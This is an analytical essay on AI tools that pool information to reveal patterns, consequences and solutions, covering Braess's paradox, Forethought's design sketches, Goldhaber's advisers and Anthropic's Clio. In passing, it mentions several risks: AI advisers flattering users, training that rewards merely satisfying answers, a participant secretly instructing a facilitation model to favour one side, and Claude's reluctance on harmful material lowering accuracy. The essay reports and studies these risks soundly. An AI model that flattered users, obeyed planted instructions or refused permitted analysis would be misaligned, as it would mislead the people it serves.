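# Using AI to reveal patterns, consequences and shared solutions that individuals cannot see

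## What a single person cannot see

Several recent proposals would use artificial intelligence (AI) to show people facts about their common situation that none of them can observe alone, and leave them to decide what to do. These facts are of three kinds. A *hidden pattern* is a regularity that people can see only by pooling many cases. A *hidden consequence* is an effect of an action that the actor does not see because it is delayed or distant, or because only many actions together produce it. A *shared solution* is an option that the people concerned would accept but have not found, or do not know the others accept.

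Being cleverer or more attentive would not help a person see these patterns, consequences and solutions, because one person has too little information. They see too few cases to recognize a pattern. The consequences of an action fall on somebody else, come later, or are spread in portions too small to notice. A shared solution depends on what other people would agree to, which only they know.

### A pattern across many patients

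If a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, a doctor with 300 patients on it will probably see no cases and have no reason to suspect the drug. Each patient has a 0.999 chance of escaping harm, so the chance that all 300 escape is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. A register of a million patients on the same drug would contain about 1,000 cases.

Those million patients would fill the lists of some 3,300 such doctors. About 2,470 of the doctors would see no case, about 740 would see one, and about 120 would see two or more. Each of the 1,000 injuries may well have been seen by a doctor, but no doctor saw the rate, which is a property of the whole group of patients. About a dozen doctors would see three or more cases by chance alone and, going by their own lists, would overestimate the risk as 1 in 100 or higher.

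The calculation slightly overstates the register's advantage, because it assumes that everyone can recognise the harm as caused by the drug. If the harm is an ordinary heart complaint that 1 in 1,000 similar people would develop anyway, and the drug doubles that rate, the doctor would expect 0.6 cases instead of 0.3 and would still have a 55% chance of seeing none. The register would contain about 2,000 cases instead of the expected 1,000. Chance would seldom move a count of 1,000 by more than about 60, so the excess would be clear, but the count alone would not establish that the drug caused it. Doctors might have given the drug to people who were already more ill, and a bigger register would reduce random variation without ruling that out.

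The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in *Public Opinion* (1922) that infant mortality often fell after officials published comparative statistics on it. He argued that until then, those babies had been missing from officials' and voters' picture of their surroundings. He gave no figures, and places that publish such statistics may already be inclined to act on them. His explanation is still plausible, because the statistics let people compare death rates for the first time, even though someone had witnessed each death.

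### A consequence that no driver sees

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey take longer. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes from the same start to the same destination. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes (number of cars)/100 minutes, and ends with a wide road, which takes 45 minutes whatever the traffic. The southern route has a wide road first and a narrow one second. Drivers on the slower route save time by switching, so the traffic settles at 2,000 cars on each, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

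Now the authorities open a shortcut between the midpoints of the two routes that takes no time to cross. A driver can start on the northern narrow road, cross over, and finish on the southern narrow road, avoiding both wide ones. The first driver to try this arrives in 40 minutes, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one, so the shortcut is the best choice for each driver whatever the rest do. Once everybody uses it, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

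| What the other 3,999 drivers do | Trip for one driver on an old route | Trip for one driver on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly between the old routes | 65 minutes | 40 minutes |
| All take the shortcut | 85 minutes | 80 minutes |

A driver can see the traffic but not her own effect on it. If she alone gives up the shortcut, she takes one car off one narrow road and shortens every other driver's trip by 0.6 seconds, which nobody would notice. Across the 3,999 other drivers, that saves about 40 minutes in total, while her own trip takes 5 minutes longer.

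She also could not learn from her own experiments that everyone would save 15 minutes if they all avoided the shortcut. If she avoids it for a week, she arrives five minutes later each day and correctly concludes that the shortcut is quicker for her.

### A solution that knowledge alone does not deliver

The shared solution is for all 4,000 drivers to stay off the shortcut, since they all prefer 65 minutes to 80. Anyone with a map and the traffic counts could work this out and announce it, but the announcement would not change any number in the table. Even a driver who believes it and trusts the others to keep to the old routes can finish in 40 minutes by taking the shortcut.

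The drivers need something that changes the choice itself. The authorities could close the shortcut or charge a toll to use it. With traffic evenly split, the shortcut saves 25 minutes, so a toll that drivers mind more than 25 minutes of travel would keep them on the old routes. Researchers have used the paradox to explain real cases in which traffic improved after a major road closed. Information still matters, because each driver's own experience suggests that closing the shortcut would take away the quickest way to work. Drivers who have seen the whole calculation have grounds to vote for the closure.

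When the only obstacle is a mistake about other people, learning the truth can be enough to remove it. In pluralistic ignorance, for example, most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Shared solutions can also stay hidden because nobody has put them into words yet, or because bargainers conceal the least they would accept for fear that the other side will hold them to it.

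### Who should hold the wider picture

Writers were arguing about this problem well before computers were in common use. Lippmann began his book with an island where English, French and German residents stayed friends for six weeks after their countries went to war in 1914, because the mail steamer had not yet brought the news. He argued that people act on a picture of the world, which he called a pseudo-environment, but their actions have consequences in the real one. He described the world of politics as "out of reach, out of sight, out of mind". He did not expect newspapers to close the gap between the picture and the world, and he thought it a fiction that every citizen could form a competent opinion on every public question. He wanted independent experts, with a permanent section for each federal department, to explain the unseen facts to the people who had to decide.

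Much of Lippmann's plan consists of safeguards. The investigating staff would be separate from the executive staff, with secure funding, tenure for life and a right to examine all papers. He warned that experts enjoy power and that, unless somebody defines their function correctly, they will pass on the facts they think appropriate and so end up making the decision themselves.

In *The Public and Its Problems*, the philosopher John Dewey (1927) called a transaction private when its effects stay mainly with the people who take part in it. When the effects on other people are serious enough to need control, those people form a public. But they often do not recognize themselves as one, because they suffer the effects without tracing them to their origin; the consequences are "felt rather than perceived". Dewey's example was the American farmer after the First World War. Politicians had urged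 farmers to grow more, prices had risen, and farmers had taken on mortgages. Once peace came, impoverished foreign countries could not buy, while the costs of farming stayed high. A farmer who knew the state of his own accounts could hardly have known how trade, debt and currency had combined to produce it.

The best-known account of why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions is a 1936 article by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton listed ignorance as one cause among several. People also assume that what worked before will work again, and they can want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider any others. A tool that reveals consequences can reduce ignorance, but it helps less when people could have looked for the consequences and chose not to.

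Dewey agreed with Lippmann that inquiry is work for experts, but they disagreed about who should use the results. Lippmann's experts report to the people who make decisions, whereas Dewey wanted the findings shared with the public, because a specialised class loses touch with the needs it is supposed to serve. He wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Ordinary people need to be able to judge how the results of an investigation bear on their common concerns, but they don't need to be able to carry it out. Dewey answered the objection that they would judge badly by saying that nobody could tell how well they would do while they lacked the facts.

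In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) doubted that a central authority could gather all the relevant knowledge. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine, a ship sailing half empty or a surplus in a warehouse. This knowledge changes from day to day, and people at the scene have it. Statistics omit it because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, and he concluded that the decision should rest with the "man on the spot".

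Hayek acknowledged that the "man on the spot" sees too little on his own to fit his plans into the wider system, and argued that prices make this possible. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared, and without anyone surveying the whole market.

Hayek's objection seems to me strongest against a centre that issues orders from pooled data. It has less force against one that publishes the data for people to combine with what they already know. The risk of a drug is general knowledge, and Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may be best placed to hold knowledge of that kind. The price of the tablets would not have revealed the risk. But the register lacks the doctor's knowledge that this patient forgets doses and that one has weak kidneys. The drivers each have an accurate local signal,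 the length of the trip, but they all end up worse off by following it because it leaves out the delay that each imposes on the rest. A toll would correct the signal, and a toll is a price, but whoever sets it needs to know the traffic on the whole network.

In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart asked how technology could directly help an individual understand a complex situation, isolate the factors that matter and solve the problem. In the version published as *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) counted faster comprehension and better comprehension as separate gains.

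### The basic technical terms

Lippmann's statistics were counts, and a clerk can count only what fits a category somebody has already defined. But people put much of what they know about their situation into words, in complaints, case notes and comments on plans. A *language model* is an AI system that can read, summarise and write text. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. It can read more case notes than any office of clerks, but it can also write a fluent summary containing a claim that nobody made.

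To compare texts, a program first turns each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for the text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Real embeddings commonly have hundreds of numbers or more. A made-up example with two will do here:

- "My knees ache since I began these tablets": (0.9, 0.2)
- "Joint pain on new medicine": (0.8, 0.3)
- "The pharmacy closes too early": (0.1, 0.9)

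A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*, drawn as arrows from the same point: cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two complaints about pain score 0.99, though they share no words. The complaint about knees and the one about the pharmacy score 0.32.

*Clustering* automatically sorts items into groups of similar items. In one common method, k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k provisional centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The analyst does not have to define a category such as "joint pain" in advance. But the program returns k groups even if the texts do not naturally fall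 into that number, and a complaint made by only a few people can disappear into a larger group. Hayek's point about lumping unlike things together applies to clustering as much as to a census.

Similar complaints still have to be explained once they have been grouped. *Sensemaking* means turning scattered observations into an account of a situation that people can act on. For the reports of joint pain, it would include asking whether the patients were older than average, whether the pain began after the first dose, and whether a newspaper story had prompted people to write in. *Decision support* means giving people information, arguments or options while leaving the decision to them. For example, software might show a doctor the risk of 1 in 1,000 and the kinds of patient who face a higher one. The doctor and the patient still have to weigh that risk against the illness the drug treats.

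## The argument for building tools that show it

Since 2024 a small group of writers has proposed AI tools that would do much of the work Lippmann gave to his experts, and do it for anyone who asked. They expect governments and the public to face large decisions at short notice because of AI, and they doubt that people are ready to make them well. They call their subject "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people work out what is true.

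The researcher Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (January 2024) lists work for people who think AI may transform the world within ten years. He suggested an organisation that would use AI to review the evidence on important questions and publish its reasoning for critics to spot-check, much as GiveWell does for its charity recommendations. His later essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues for making AI better at understanding the world relative to its skill at building new technology. He also wanted evaluators to test whether people do worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing it with an AI, which would suggest that the AI misleads them.

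In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Zershaaneh Qureshi (2025) argued for building these tools to readers of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Qureshi thought a few hundred people should work on them for now, because nobody yet knows which work will be useful. The most detailed plans are in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The series covers tools for judging public claims, foreseeing events, making personal decisions and reaching agreements.

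The agreement among these writers is weak evidence that they are right, because they did not form their views independently. Qureshi drew extensively on earlier work by Forethought, and Forethought thanks Finnveden for his input.

### What the tools would do

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes "scenario planning on tap", a tool for finding hidden consequences. Suppose a council is thinking of closing its town centre to cars. An official types in the plan and settles the important details. The program identifies the main actors, such as shopkeepers, bus companies and commuters. Language models play these actors, and another model, the "game master", judges how their decisions combine. The program runs the scenario hundreds of times, then reports which outcomes were most common and where a small change would have altered the result.

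If the shops lose trade in 70 runs out of 100, the council has learned how the game master behaves, but it can't conclude that the shops face a 70% risk, because a bias in the game master would affect every run. Forethought concedes that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and suggests trying the method on past events whose outcomes are known.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes "fast facilitation", a tool that would look for shared solutions. A program would interview between 3 and 300 people in private, at times that suit them. It would map where they agree and disagree, work out whose views are most likely to change that map, and put a proposal to the group. Members would approve the proposal or complain, and the program would revise it in response to complaints. Forethought considers this fairly feasible with present technology,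 though a participant might lie or secretly give the model instructions to favour one side.

For individual decisions, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on "angels-on-the-shoulder" describes a "deep briefing". Within moments, it would summarise the options, the trade-offs, the main uncertainties and the incentives of the other people involved, leaving the choice to the user. But as Hayek would have recognised, much of what matters in a real decision is hard for the user to put into words, so the program may never receive it.

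### The argument in five claims

None of these writers lays the argument out in full, but together their proposals depend on five claims:

1. Serious harms come from things that nobody can see from their own position.
2. AI can bring those things to light cheaply.
3. People who see them will act better.
4. The tools will help people understand more than they help people deceive.
5. Building the tools early matters, because good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves.

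*Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought's piece on collective epistemics, gives a rough cost for showing short notes of context beside misleading posts anywhere on the internet. A language model might need to produce about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to deal with one post, which would cost 1 to 10 cents. If 10,000 people read the post, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader.

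A program that checked the rhetoric of everything one person reads would cost far more. At 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five calls to the model per sentence, each of 1,000 tokens, it would use 3 million tokens an hour, at a cost of at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Revealing something is therefore cheapest when many people need to know the same thing. These figures don't measure whether the output is accurate.

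### Whether the harms were really out of sight

80,000 Hours argues that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, overlooking consequences or missing a better solution, rather than from a wish to do harm. Some of its examples fit this claim poorly, such as institutions ignoring climate scientists for decades and responding badly to early warnings of COVID-19. In both cases somebody had already warned of the danger, so a tool for discovering it would have added little. The people in charge needed a reason to believe the warning or to act on it.

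Other facts stay hidden because someone conceals them. Forethought cites the tobacco and sugar lobbies as powerful groups that distorted what the public believed. A company that hides a hazard from journalists will also hide it from software that reads public documents. Forethought accepts that its proposed tool for analysing public information would often have the least information where people need it most.

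That leaves cases like the rare side effect of a drug, where the facts are scattered and nobody is concealing them. Finnveden thinks ignorance also explains most of the risk of AI taking power from humans, since hardly anyone powerful wants that to happen. He writes that his estimate of the probability would more than halve if people judged the risk well. This is one person's judgement, and it still allows for a sizeable risk even if everyone were well informed.

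### When everybody knows and nothing changes

Many collective problems are common knowledge and persist because of incentives. Drivers on Braess's shortcut can understand their situation perfectly, yet any one of them who leaves the shortcut while the others stay will have a slower trip. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people often know about a problem but fail to act or coordinate. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments often leads leaders to fight when a settlement would be better for both sides.

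Better information solves only one of those problems. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If A has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both gain from any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. But if A thinks its chance is 80%, it will demand at least 70, and if B thinks A's chance is 50%, it will offer at most 60. They fight even though both would gain from a settlement, and a forecast they both trusted would let them find one.

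Now suppose both countries know that B is rearming and that A's chance of winning will fall to 20% next year. B could then reopen any settlement and leave A with no more than 30. B may sincerely promise not to, but A cannot enforce the promise. If most of the territory's value lies in later years, A does better by fighting now, for an expected 50. A tool that revealed this shift to A would therefore give it a reason to attack.

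Defenders of the tools can reply that people need a shared understanding of a problem before they will agree to bind themselves, as the drivers would by voting to close the shortcut. Some of Forethought's sketches also deal with commitment directly. An AI intermediary could check whether each side is keeping a deal without revealing either side's secrets to the other, and an automated arbitrator could release money held in escrow when somebody breaks a contract. In the example, inspections that reliably kept B from rearming would restore the bargain.

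The reply seems right, but it adds a condition to the claim. People will act better if they can see the problem and also hold one another to the solution. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not exist yet.

People also have to want the knowledge. A commenter on Forethought's discussion of the good and bad effects of AI treated a society's grasp of the truth as roughly the product of how much people try to understand and how well they can. If few people try, doubling their ability adds little. The commenter also suggested that people who feel threatened stop asking what is true and look for allies.

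Handing people a finished analysis may also lose some of the benefit. A scenario planning practitioner, replying to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, wrote that the main value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. Readers of an automated report would skip that exercise and might consider only the options the report includes.

A bargaining experiment gives another reason to doubt that advice is enough. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with a different form of AI help in each game. The players preferred an AI that advised them and left the decision to them, but at least in this setting, groups gained most when their members could let an AI bargain for them.

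### Understanding and deception

Finnveden's list pairs hopes for AI with fears. AI could investigate difficult questions cheaply and report honestly, but it could also become far better than people at persuasion, so that what people believe depends on who controls the AI. He proposed comparing how well a system persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of any claim. His 2024 essay cites one test in which the models available then were significantly better at persuading people of true claims. This evidence is encouraging but thin, and developers have since replaced those models.

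80,000 Hours argues that because malicious people are uncommon, helping everyone to understand and coordinate should usually do good. But ordinary self-interest can also cause harm. A firm that can foresee prices better than its customers may exploit them without malice. Forethought calls its own forecasting tools "double-edged swords", and notes that if better answers require more computing, the richest users will have the best forecasts. Tools that help people agree can also help companies collude. As a remedy, Forethought proposes distributing the tools widely, but users with equal access would still have different budgets for running them.

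A tool's design can favour honest users. In one of Forethought's examples, politicians switch to subtler language when software flags manipulative rhetoric, but software that traces claims to their origin holds up better because origins are hard to fake. The public would gain overall even though the politicians adapted.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* includes a counterpoint. Building a good tool against misinformation currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible groups tend to have more of. As AI takes over development, computing power will matter more, and anyone with money can buy it.

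A tool can also mislead people without anyone intending it. Developers can check a weather forecast against the weather, but they can't check an analysis of an ethical question that way, so they may train the system on whether people find its answers helpful. People are poor judges of helpfulness, and the training may reward answers that merely satisfy them. Of the five claims, this one looks the least secure as a general statement, though it may hold for particular tools whose answers somebody can check.

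### Reasons to build early

According to Forethought, the better people's information and methods are, the more easily they recognise what would further improve their reasoning. It cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of reasoning improving this way, and cults that make members cut off relatives who ask questions as an example of it getting worse. AI adds other feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can carry over, and the first widely used systems shape what customers expect from later ones. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, which its author calls speculative fiction, describes AI helping people to keep false beliefs indefinitely.

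Forethought acknowledges that some forces counteract the loops. Deceiving people takes effort and provokes opposition, and institutions learn to cope with new kinds of deception. Whether the starting point matters depends on how strong these forces are compared with the loops.

Suppose the quality of a society's reasoning is scored from 0 to 1, with a tipping point at 0.5, and the loops widen the distance from that point by 20% a year. After ten years, a society that starts at 0.55 reaches about 0.81, and one that starts at 0.45 falls to about 0.19. If correction also closes 25% of the distance each year, the distance shrinks by a net 5% a year, and the two societies end at about 0.53 and 0.47. These numbers are invented, and Forethought offers no measurements to replace them.

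It does give a reason to expect the loops to outpace correction: AI will make distortion faster and cheaper while people and institutions adapt at human speed. But fact-checkers and regulators can use AI too, and the proposed tools are meant to speed up their work. The argument holds only if correction stays slow without a special effort, which is plausible where deceivers have money and checkers don't.

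Finnveden adds a reason that does not depend on loops. In many political disputes, nobody yet knows which side a careful AI analysis will favour, so all sides can accept the method as fair. Once the method has contradicted a party's position, that party has a motive to call it unreliable. A party that endorsed the method early can still do this, but the reversal would be more embarrassing.

Building early is also risky, because a mediocre tool may win people's trust before a better one exists and then keep that trust by recommending itself. Forethought answers that some tool will come first anyway, and that if careful developers wait, careless ones may build it instead.

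There is also less reason to hurry with software if AI will soon write it cheaply. Starting early makes more sense for work that takes people time, such as recording expert judgements to train on, establishing a track record and arranging for outsiders to audit the tools.

### Trusted advisers and the intelligence explosion

Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, makes the most ambitious claim for tools of this kind. His subject is the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in AI progress that might begin once AI systems can design more capable AI systems. He starts from three premises:

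- People turn to AI advisers that they trust.
- The advisers deserve this trust, because they consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves.
- The advisers have shared standards of reasoning, so that different advisers and the people they advise can trust one another's reasoning.

Goldhaber concludes that the advisers would recommend avoiding an intelligence explosion "if and only if this is in fact a real danger", and that humanity could coordinate around the advice. He opposes building advisers to argue for a particular policy, because people could no longer trust such advisers.

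Reliable methods aren't enough to meet the "if and only if" condition, because they still give some wrong answers, especially about an event that has never happened. Suppose nine advisers are each right nine times in ten. If they made their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. If their shared standards led them all to make the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong in one case in ten. The standards that would help people coordinate therefore also make a second opinion less likely to catch a mistake.

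In Goldhaber's first scenario, everyone in the world has an adviser, and each person knows that the others are reaching similar conclusions. This common knowledge sets off a cascade of opinion among a supermajority of people, which halts the race to build superintelligence. But even if the advice were correct and unanimous, shared belief alone would not be enough to change what developers do.

Suppose a developer values a world in which everyone pauses at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and winning the race safely at W. If the chance of catastrophe is c, racing while everyone else pauses is worth (1 − c)W, so the developer does better to pause only if (1 − c)W is less than 1. Two developers who agree that c is 30% can therefore choose differently because they value winning differently. If one values winning at 1.2, racing is worth 0.84 to it, so it pauses. If the other values winning at 2, racing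 is worth 1.4 to it, so it races.

A developer's choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose it is sure that a rival will race regardless, and thinks that joining in would not add to the danger. Pausing would then let the rival win without reducing the risk. If the developer would rather win than lose, it will race even if the chance of catastrophe is 90%. Every developer could be in this position and keep racing, even knowing that the others dread a catastrophe too.

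A worried public can change this if it can get a law passed and enforced. But many of the people in Goldhaber's supermajority would have no vote in the countries where the developers work. He lists six doubts about his argument, including that advisers may flatter their users, that their makers may bias them, and that wise AI may arrive too late. He does not list the possibility that people who accept the danger may race anyway.

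His second scenario comes closer to an answer. Governments consult advisers that explain the strategic situation and recommend hardware and institutions for verifying that others keep the peace. With verification, a developer could expect its rivals to pause. The developer for whom winning is worth 2 would still gain by cheating, so it would also have to face a penalty. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8. An adviser could work out that figure, but governments would have to admit the inspectors and impose the penalty, and a rival state might refuse to accept either.

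## Finding patterns that no single case shows

Companies already use software that finds hidden patterns in large collections of text, though nobody has yet built an adviser as reliable as the ones Goldhaber imagines. The best-documented example is Clio, which the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Staff could not read the conversations themselves because people send millions of messages a day, and many contain private or distressing material (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Language models read the conversations instead, and in ordinary research the analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations.

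### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio works in six steps:

1. A small, cheap language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Ordinary code records simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns one of these answers into an embedding. Because it embeds the answer and not the conversation, the choice of question decides what counts as similar. A question about topic and a question about the user's style of writing would sort the same conversations differently.
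3. The k-means method sorts the embeddings into clusters, often thousands of them.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. The program gathers similar clusters under broader headings, then gathers those under broader ones still.
6. An analyst explores the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by another attribute, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

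Each step in Clio's grouping discards detail. In a real conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a player of a Roblox game asked why their crew would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio filed the request under advice on competitive gaming, then under gaming and sports business strategies, and then under creating and analysing media and entertainment. The narrowest heading is right, but an analyst who read only the broadest would misunderstand the request.

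Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the first step. A person spending one minute on each conversation would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks.

### How well it recovers known topics

To test Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew, its developers had Claude write 19,476 artificial ones in 15 languages, on 20 broad topics such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered them without seeing the list of topics, then matched each cluster to the topic that fitted best. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged from about 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

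The test was easier than real use. Claude both wrote and sorted the conversations, and the developers supplied the correct list of topics for the last step. Each topic had nearly 1,000 conversations on average, so the score is weak evidence of performance on rare topics. When Clio generated its own broad headings, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

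Accuracy fell to 84% on a second artificial set, which covered 18 harmful topics and is the more relevant test for a company looking for misuse. The developers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material, which probably worsened both the test conversations and the sorting.

Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

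### A network of spam accounts

Clio's clearest success was finding a large cluster of conversations, from many different accounts, that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. People often make such requests, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a moderator who read only one would have had too little evidence to suspect spam. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that somebody was running them together to produce spam, and removed them.

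The cluster led staff to investigate, and their investigation supplied the proof. Anthropic's safety runs omit two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so the case shows that the method can expose such a network but not how reliably it does so.

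Clio has also revealed patterns in other software's mistakes. Anthropic's filters for harmful content had been flagging people who wanted help with their CVs, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. Engineers who see a cluster of wrongly flagged CVs can recognise a fault to fix, where a single case would look like a stray error.

Clio is not useful for finding a single serious case, and it can miss patterns that exist. It also covers only what people typed. Researchers have since used it to study conversations in which AI may weaken users' judgement, but a transcript seldom shows what users hoped for or did afterwards.

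### Interviewing 80,508 people

A company can also ask its users directly. Anthropic has built an interviewing tool to do this. Researchers set the goals of a study, and Claude drafts questions for them to revise. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, it sorts the answers into themes, which the researchers check.

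Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the largest use of the tool so far. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did, in 70 languages. The largest earlier qualitative studies Anthropic could find had about 60,000 participants.

Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude followed up by asking what greater productivity would make possible, they spoke of time with their families. One office worker in Colombia had been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. A tick-box survey would probably have recorded only the first answer.

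Claude sorted each person's main hope into a single category. The largest, at 19%, was doing better work by handing routine tasks to AI. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes. The most common worry was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%).

The interviews also showed that hopes and fears tend to go together. People who valued AI for emotional support were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Each person knew their own mixed feelings but could not see how common they were without the pooled interviews.

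Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to say they had seen reliance on AI weaken people's thinking, while only 4% of tradespeople said they had. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, and less in schools and universities, where students may use it as a shortcut. But the educators' figure could also be higher simply because they observe many students, while tradespeople may be reporting mainly on themselves.

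### Who did not answer

Of the 80,508 respondents, 67% viewed AI positively. With a sample that large, random variation would seldom move the figure by more than 0.3 percentage points, but a large sample doesn't correct for bias in who chose to take part. If users who liked AI were one and a half times as likely as the rest to accept the invitation, the true share among all invited users would be about 58%.

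The study also missed everyone who had never used Claude or had tried it and given up. Nearly half of the respondents came from North America and Western Europe, and fewer than a thousand came from Central Asia. The results therefore cannot establish what the world wants from AI, or even what Claude's users as a whole want. The company that ran the study also has a commercial interest in the answer.

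Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents were active users who already found Claude worthwhile. The interviewer also asked for hopes first and then for concerns that ran against them, which Anthropic says may have led people to describe the two as linked. It argues that if the questions had created the link, the link should be about equally strong for every subject. But people who named a benefit were 1.6 to 3 times as likely to name the matching harm, depending on the subject.

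This reply is partly convincing. The order of the questions probably does not explain the differences between subjects, but it could have raised all the figures. Talkativeness could have raised them too, since people who give long answers will mention more benefits and more harms. Comparisons within the sample are still safer than the overall percentages, provided that the people being compared had similar reasons for taking part.

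### Patterns that are not there

A program that examines thousands of clusters will find some striking ones by luck. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 clusters to see which became more common after a product launch, and accepts any increase that chance would produce only 5% of the time. If the launch changed nothing, about 50 clusters would still pass, each with a plausible title written by a language model.

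Now suppose the launch did affect 20 of the clusters, and the test detects 80% of real changes. The analyst would get 16 true findings, plus 49 false ones from the other 980 clusters. About three-quarters of the findings would be false, and the analyst could not tell from the list which ones.

The usual remedy is *holdout data*. Before looking for patterns, the analyst sets aside a random half of the conversations. She searches the other half, then tests her 65 findings on the half she set aside. Patterns that arose by chance are unlikely to recur in new data, so only two or three of the 49 false findings should pass again. If the test still detects 80% of real changes, about 13 of the 16 true findings will pass too.

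Splitting the data makes small changes harder to detect, because each half contains fewer conversations. The analyst can also use the holdout only once. If she rewords her question after seeing the results and tries again, she has started searching the holdout as well.

A related problem is that readers usually see the findings but not the failed attempts. *Preregistration* addresses this by having researchers publish, before they see the data, what they will test, how they will test it and what will count as a result. Researchers can still use Clio to find things nobody thought to look for, then preregister a test of those findings and run it on new conversations.

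Drug regulators faced the same difficulty long before language models. They collect reports of suspected side effects and look for combinations of drug and symptom that come up unusually often. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports about a drug (4%) mention joint pain, compared with 1% of reports about all other drugs. That 4-to-1 ratio would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't measure the drug's risk, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. With thousands of drugs and symptoms to combine, some high ratios will also occur by chance, so reviewers go back to the individual cases.

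### False patterns that survive a second test

Some false patterns come from the question the researcher asks, and these pass a holdout test easily. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking Claude to infer each user's attitude to running. Claude will find an attitude in every conversation. It might decide that somebody who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even when nothing went wrong.

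Both halves of the data would contain the same mistake, so a second test would appear to confirm it. Anthropic advises researchers to let Claude answer "nothing notable" or to select the relevant conversations before clustering them.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use its tool for studying conversations. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work in over half of the conversations it studied, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

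The teams had to settle their questions before the main run because every revision would have needed another privacy review. They first tried the questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats and check Claude's answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories in the main run. Anthropic withheld all the results from one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

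Tamkin and colleagues say that analysts should treat Clio's results as leads to investigate, and that Anthropic does not punish users based on a cluster alone. This approach works when somebody can follow the lead, as the staff did with the spam accounts. The outside teams could not, because the privacy rules barred them from reading any of the conversations behind a cluster.

### How private the conversations are

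Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details. The program then discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations. The model that describes the remaining clusters has the same instructions as the first, and a final model deletes any description in which it detects private details.

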